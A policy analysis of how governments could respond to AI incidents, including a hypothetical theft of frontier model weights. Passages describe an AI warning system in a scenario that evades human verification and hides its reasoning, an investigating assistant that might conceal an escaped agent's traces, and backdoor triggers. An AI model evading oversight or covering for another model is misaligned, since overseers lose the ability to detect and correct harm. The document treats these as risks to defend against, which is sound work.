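In an AI incident, officials can use only the help that arrives before they have to decide. The table compares how long each mechanism took in past cases and what governments already had in place at the start.

| Mechanism | Lead time | What had to exist first | What it yields | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order (US export controls, 2026) | Less than a day | Legal power over a company | A halt to access | Officials act on evidence that no independent expert has checked |
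| Standby contract (EU Cybersecurity Reserve) | 48 hours for an answer | Chosen firms and agreed terms | People who can trace a break-in | Too many clients call at once |
| Approved test methods (South Korea) | 10 days | A rule, a procedure and private laboratories | Widespread testing | The methods go out of date |
| Ready-made trial (RECOVERY) | 9 days to the first patient, 89 more to a result | Research nurses, health records and quick approvals | A reliable answer to one question | Supplies or funding lapse between crises |
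| Outside panel (encryption review) | 14 days | An agreed way to measure danger | A judgement that others can check | The company chooses who sees the evidence |
| Emergency purchasing (British PPE) | Weeks | Goods already on sale | Large quantities | Buyers cannot tell good offers from bad |
| Advance purchase agreement (US vaccines) | Median of 54 days to a contract, then months to delivery | Products in development and contracts to reuse | A product and a place in the queue | The product comes late or never |
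| Taskforce (UK) | 6 weeks to a vaccine team, 8 months to the first AI model tests | A chair whom somebody competent can vouch for | Judgement and some authority | Ministers copy the name without the authority |
| Hiring exception (US) | 5 weeks at best, usually 3 to 6 months | Experts free to leave their jobs | Staff who answer to the government | The job ends before the clearance arrives |
| Standing institute (UK) | Months to build, then days | Funding and companies' consent | Comparable tests of successive models | Companies withhold their models |
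| Market commitment | 1 to 3 years to contracts | A specification and a trusted test | Competition to make a product | The product passes the test but is useless |

The lead times are only a rough guide because they start from different events, such as a minister's approval or a request for proposals. Almost everything that started within two weeks relied on something that already existed: an export law, a list of security firms, a procedure written for Zika, a network of research nurses, or a decade of work on new encryption. British buyers of protective equipment had little such preparation but still moved quickly, and they wasted about two-thirds of the money.

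### Stolen weights: the first 72 hours

The Institute for Law & AI describes a hypothetical theft that would test most of these mechanisms. Hackers steal the weights of a frontier model that is good at biological design and that its developer was withholding from the public while it worked on safeguards. They post the file on dark-web forums and with "bulletproof" hosts, which ignore takedown requests. Intelligence agencies then see several groups trying to download it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

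Suppose a leaked model file is two terabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in about four and a half hours, so a single host could send out 16 copies in three days, and anyone who has a copy can pass it on. Officials should assume from the first afternoon that they will not get the file back. They urgently need to find out what the model can do without its safeguards and who can run it.

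Reporting laws may not alert governments in time. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares the deadlines. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a developer's lawyers could argue that a theft alone poses no such risk. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. The EU's code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

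A theft is easier to handle than the incidents of 2026 in one respect, because the government doesn't need the developer's permission to examine a file that anyone can download. Asking the developer for a clean copy would still be safer. Britain's AI Security Institute could probably run its standard tests within days, and would already have results if the company had shared the model earlier.

A government without such a team would depend on the developer's own account. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three crisis exercises in which this happened. In each session, 15 to 20 senior German, Dutch or French officials played Cabinet ministers during a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using a state-backed AI model. The ministers had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves. They also had no agreed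 threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. In the second half, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the ministers lost whatever leverage they had over the first developer.

The government could issue an emergency order on the first day, but it would have no single company to send it to. The Commerce Department's letter worked in June because Anthropic controlled its own models. Here the government could order domestic hosts to delete the file and ask cloud companies to look out for customers running it. A model this large needs many specialised chips, which most people would have to rent, so these measures would slow amateurs more than a foreign state. Meanwhile, firms on standby contracts could trace the break-in and check whether rival developers had the same weakness. New recruits, taskforces and purchase agreements would contribute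 nothing by the third day.

### Two weeks

A panel of outside experts could deliver a judgement by day 14, as the cryptographers did in November. Its job would be harder than theirs, because biologists have no agreed figure for how much AI help is too much, whereas cryptographers already agreed on how much computation makes an attack practical.

South Korea's approach to virus tests would suit this stage. The government could send several laboratories the stolen model along with a second model whose abilities it already knew, then rely only on the laboratories that assessed the second model correctly. Ten days is realistic only if officials have already chosen the laboratories and written the instructions. South Korea needed about 60 days when it first used this approach, for Zika.

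By now officials would also be spending money, perhaps on stricter customer screening by companies that make DNA to order, or on software that detects AI-assisted attacks. Emergency rules would let them sign contracts quickly, and salespeople would soon flood them with offers, as they did Britain's PPE buyers. A government that already had secret tests for defensive software could reject most of the bad offers in an afternoon.

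### Three months and a year

After three months, a taskforce with real authority could have a team and a strategy, and the first American hires might have started unclassified work. Agencies could have signed development contracts about as quickly as governments ordered vaccines in the pandemic.

Officials could also use an experiment to find out how much more dangerous the model makes an ordinary biology graduate who already has the internet. Researchers call this an uplift study, and RECOVERY shows how to run one quickly. Volunteers would attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and half of them, chosen at random, would use the model. If 20% succeed without it and 40% with it, a trial with about 80 people in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the model raises success only to 30%, each group would need about 290. The organisers could match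 RECOVERY's 89 days only if they had the tasks and ethical approval ready in advance.

After a year, a government that started from almost nothing could have a capable testing team, since Britain had more than 30 technical researchers 11 months after Ian Hogarth arrived. A market commitment launched in the first week might only just have produced its first contracts, but purchase agreements could have delivered tests, drugs or vaccines. These would matter enormously if somebody had used the stolen model to start an outbreak, so the mechanisms governments used to buy vaccines fit the possible consequences of the theft much better than the theft itself.

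The stolen file might also matter less by then. In hacking, open-weight models lag the best closed ones by only four to seven months. If biological skills follow the same pattern, people could legally download a similar model within a year or so. The theft would then mainly have left governments less time to prepare defences they would have needed anyway. That is only a guess, because open-weight developers may remove dangerous biological knowledge from their models.

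### Four differences from a pandemic

Scientists had the coronavirus's genome within weeks of the first cases, so laboratories everywhere could start from the same evidence. In an AI incident, the company would own the model's weights and logs, so outside experts might not have the same access to evidence.

Victims can work out a good deal on their own, however. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed the July break-in from more than 17,000 events recorded on its own systems, though it did not know which model had attacked it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that on 26 August OpenAI's investigation identified the model mainly responsible as IM1, a research model used only inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's logs were enough to repair the damage, but finding out which model was responsible and what else it had done required OpenAI's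 records. The EU can now demand documents from developers, so this gap in access is partly a legal choice.

Vaccine makers wanted to sell, whereas an AI company may have caused the harm and have good reason to keep quiet. In a theft, though, the developer is a victim too and probably wants help. Governments are also valuable customers, and officials in the European exercises thought public funding and procurement could give them leverage to get more information. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) goes further and directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies. But funding a company also gives a government a reason to protect it. In the exercises, the state had funded the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

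Officials could count doses in a pandemic, but nobody can prove that every copy of a stolen model has been deleted. They could instead estimate how many copies are online, much as epidemiologists estimate undetected infections. Suppose two teams search independently. One finds 60 copies and the other finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's copies, so it probably found about half of all the copies. That suggests a total of around 100, of which the two teams have found 80. The estimate misses copies on disconnected computers, so it cannot show that the model is contained, but officials can use it each week to check whether their takedown campaign is working.

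Medicines also had independent regulators with established tests. For AI, it is increasingly settled which risks to test for. Zhang and colleagues find that official documents in China, the EU and US states all cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The standard for passing is less settled. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers' published danger thresholds differ substantially, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

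A new AI regulator could start by asking whether a model is more dangerous than those already on public sale, much as South Korea approved virus tests that did at least as well as its own. The standard would weaken if each new model were slightly more dangerous than the last, so this rule would suit an emergency but not a permanent regime.

### Standing teams or surge capacity

Governments and their advisers disagree about whether to keep experts on staff or call them up when needed. The Institute for Law & AI favours investing in surge capacity, arguing that a large permanent staff is expensive, that people working at the frontier have the most current knowledge, and that a reserve can adapt as threats change. The cost argument is strong. Two hundred specialists at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, ten times the budget of the US testing centre, while a reserve of the same size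 might cost several million.

In June 2026 a White House order gave officials 120 days to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's military is racing to integrate AI* interprets this as an implicit admission that the government can't permanently hire the people it would need in a crisis. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the reserve novel and untested, and expects trouble over clearance times, intellectual property and private-sector pay. The order tells officials only to "initiate efforts" and sets no date for having experts ready. It also defines "AI incident response" but doesn't use the term again in the published text. A classified annex may assign the job to someone.

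Supporters of standing capacity answer that a government in a crisis mostly uses what it already has. Chatham House compared the 2008 financial crisis, Covid and WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. It found that crises speed up existing mechanisms but rarely create them, and it recommends investing in AI safety institutes and agreements that governments can activate quickly. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues suggested a permanent US office for AI emergencies, a hotline staffed by specialists, and government auditors inside leading AI companies. They also noted that machine learning experts may lack the threat modelling and emergency planning skills this work requires. The Future Society, which works on AI emergency preparedness, says that "reporting is not response". The United States has no federal plan for what to do when an AI system crosses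 a dangerous threshold.

WannaCry partly supports each side. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but its technical credibility let it co-ordinate the response. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name.

The two camps are closer than they sound, because the Institute for Law & AI wants the government to vet and train its reservists in advance and to list the AI experts it already employs. They mainly disagree about how many people to keep permanently. One way to estimate the minimum is to count the people needed to cover shifts. According to the Institute for Government, the Treasury and other departments learned in 2008 that a crisis needs attention around the clock, and they later moved towards shift teams. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so ten desks take 42 people. Britain's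 institute could manage that for a while. A government with ten experts would need its reserve within days to give them time to rest.

A reserve cannot test every new model in ordinary months, and the British institute relies on that routine testing to notice when a model is unusual. A government that cannot afford both a reserve and a permanent team should probably start with a small permanent team, which can choose good reservists later. If an agency with no experts called up reservists, nobody inside it could judge their work.

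### Adopting AI in a hurry

A government without expertise may also rush into using AI after a shock. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, warns that US agencies that put off adopting AI will do it hastily after a crisis or a sudden change of priorities. They would then have less time for testing and security, and less bargaining power if a few companies dominated the market. As of April 2025, the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, and private-sector job adverts were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. Vaintrob wants agencies to adopt AI steadily. In case they do not, outsiders should prepare teams of experts who can be seconded quickly, along with standard procedures for introducing AI safely at speed.

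Britain's Bounce Back Loans show how easily a government drops its checks under pressure, so the warning is plausible. But governments can also rush without a crisis. Zhang and colleagues report that in early 2026, Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted an AI agent called OpenClaw so quickly that central regulators restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete important emails and data.

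Vaintrob concedes that steady adoption can also go wrong if officials stop noticing the risks or want more automation than they can safely handle. The White House now wants national security staff to have the most advanced models "without delay". An agency hurrying to obey that order could skip the same tests as one hurrying to adopt AI after a disaster.

### AI models in place of experts

By 2026, AI models could do much of the work that officials would otherwise need specialists for. Hugging Face first noticed its intruder with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyze the attack log. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the passwords and keys that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days.

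Analysts can check a model's findings by looking up the log entry behind each one. Similar models could have read all 25,000 offers of protective equipment in 2020 and flagged certificates from laboratories that did not exist. A small, competent team with good models can therefore do the work of a much larger one.

AI helps less when nobody can check its answers. A ministry with no experts could ask three models whether a company has contained its escaped agent, but it would have little idea which answer to believe. The models would still help officials ask better questions, decide which logs to demand and understand the replies, bringing them closer to being informed buyers. But the models can't obtain the logs or take responsibility for shutting down a hospital's computers.

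Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The team advises others to choose and vet such a model before an incident, though it does not object to safeguards on hosted models. Providers could help by approving incident responders in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them.

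Access can also disappear for political reasons. The US export order in June cut Britain's institute off from Anthropic's newest models within a day. The White House memorandum protects American forces from a similar loss by requiring companies to get the government's approval before they disable or alter an AI system those forces depend on. A contract clause cannot protect other governments when Washington gives the order. They need an open-weight model and the computers to run it, even if that model is some months behind the best.

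If an escaped AI agent ran on the same model as the investigators' assistant, the assistant might overlook the agent's traces or hide them. In one of the Institute for Law & AI's scenarios, a military warning system evades a rule that two analysts must verify each alert, then obscures its reasoning when investigators question it. To guard against this, investigators could use a model from another developer, plant false events in the log to test whether the assistant reports them, and read a random sample of entries themselves.

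In another of the institute's scenarios, a foreign state hides a trigger in a model that an American infrastructure company uses, and US officials might fear the same of a Chinese open-weight model. Running the model on a disconnected computer would stop it from leaking anything, but its analysis could still be misleading. Comparing two models from unrelated developers is better protection, although somebody has to decide which is right when they disagree. AI can greatly reduce the number of experts a government needs in an incident, but it makes the remaining experts more important.

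### Planning for capabilities

Governments usually plan by ranking risks and preparing for the likely ones. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this works poorly for AI because experts disagree so much about what will happen. Pandemic flu topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for asymptomatic spread. The national assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

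Their proposal, from August 2026, asks what a government must be able to do across many possible crises. It has three steps:

1. Collect varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological misuse and cyberattacks. The scenarios in each class differ in set ways, such as whether anyone intends the harm.
2. List capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, ask whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without preparing, and whether anything could replace it. Then rate how well it works and how much harm it does to others.
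3. Choose a rule for setting priorities. A cautious government might want capabilities that help in most scenarios and rarely backfire, while another might want only those that could stop a crisis.

The full exercise would cover 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios. The researchers assessed 13 of the capabilities and judged that all but one would need advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no substitutes, so a government with most of them might still fail. Mobilising the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked high under nearly every ranking rule. The exception was the rule that counted only decisive measures, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed system in 32%.

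The researchers call these figures illustrative because they rated the capabilities themselves, each at most twice. People who design a tool to find gaps in preparation may also be inclined to find them. But the cases above support the same conclusion, since nearly every quick success relied on earlier work. The researchers' most practical recommendation is to name a lead institution for each type of crisis now, which costs little. That institution would still need legal powers, and the method does not measure whether a particular government has them.

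The emergency measures that Zhang and colleagues first proposed in November 2025 follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. China's national emergency plan already lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They mainly recommend that developers commit in advance to tests and safeguards, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. For the response phase, they suggest suspending access to the model, having cloud companies cut off the hardware it runs on, and calling in experts vetted beforehand. Suspending access would do little once thieves had posted the model's weights. The other two measures would still help, but only if governments had already made arrangements with the cloud companies and the experts.

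*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends exercises that simulate the theft of a model, and separate instructions for each kind of organisation involved. Such an exercise would quickly test the timetable above. Organisers could post a harmless file on a Monday morning, tell officials to treat it as the stolen model, and record how long they take to reach a biologist, a cloud company and a lawyer who knows what orders they can legally give. They should repeat the exercise without warning when the staff have changed, and vary the scenario. According to Mengesha and colleagues, American planners in the mid-2000s derived a list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, and the list leaned towards terrorism because 12 of them involved it.
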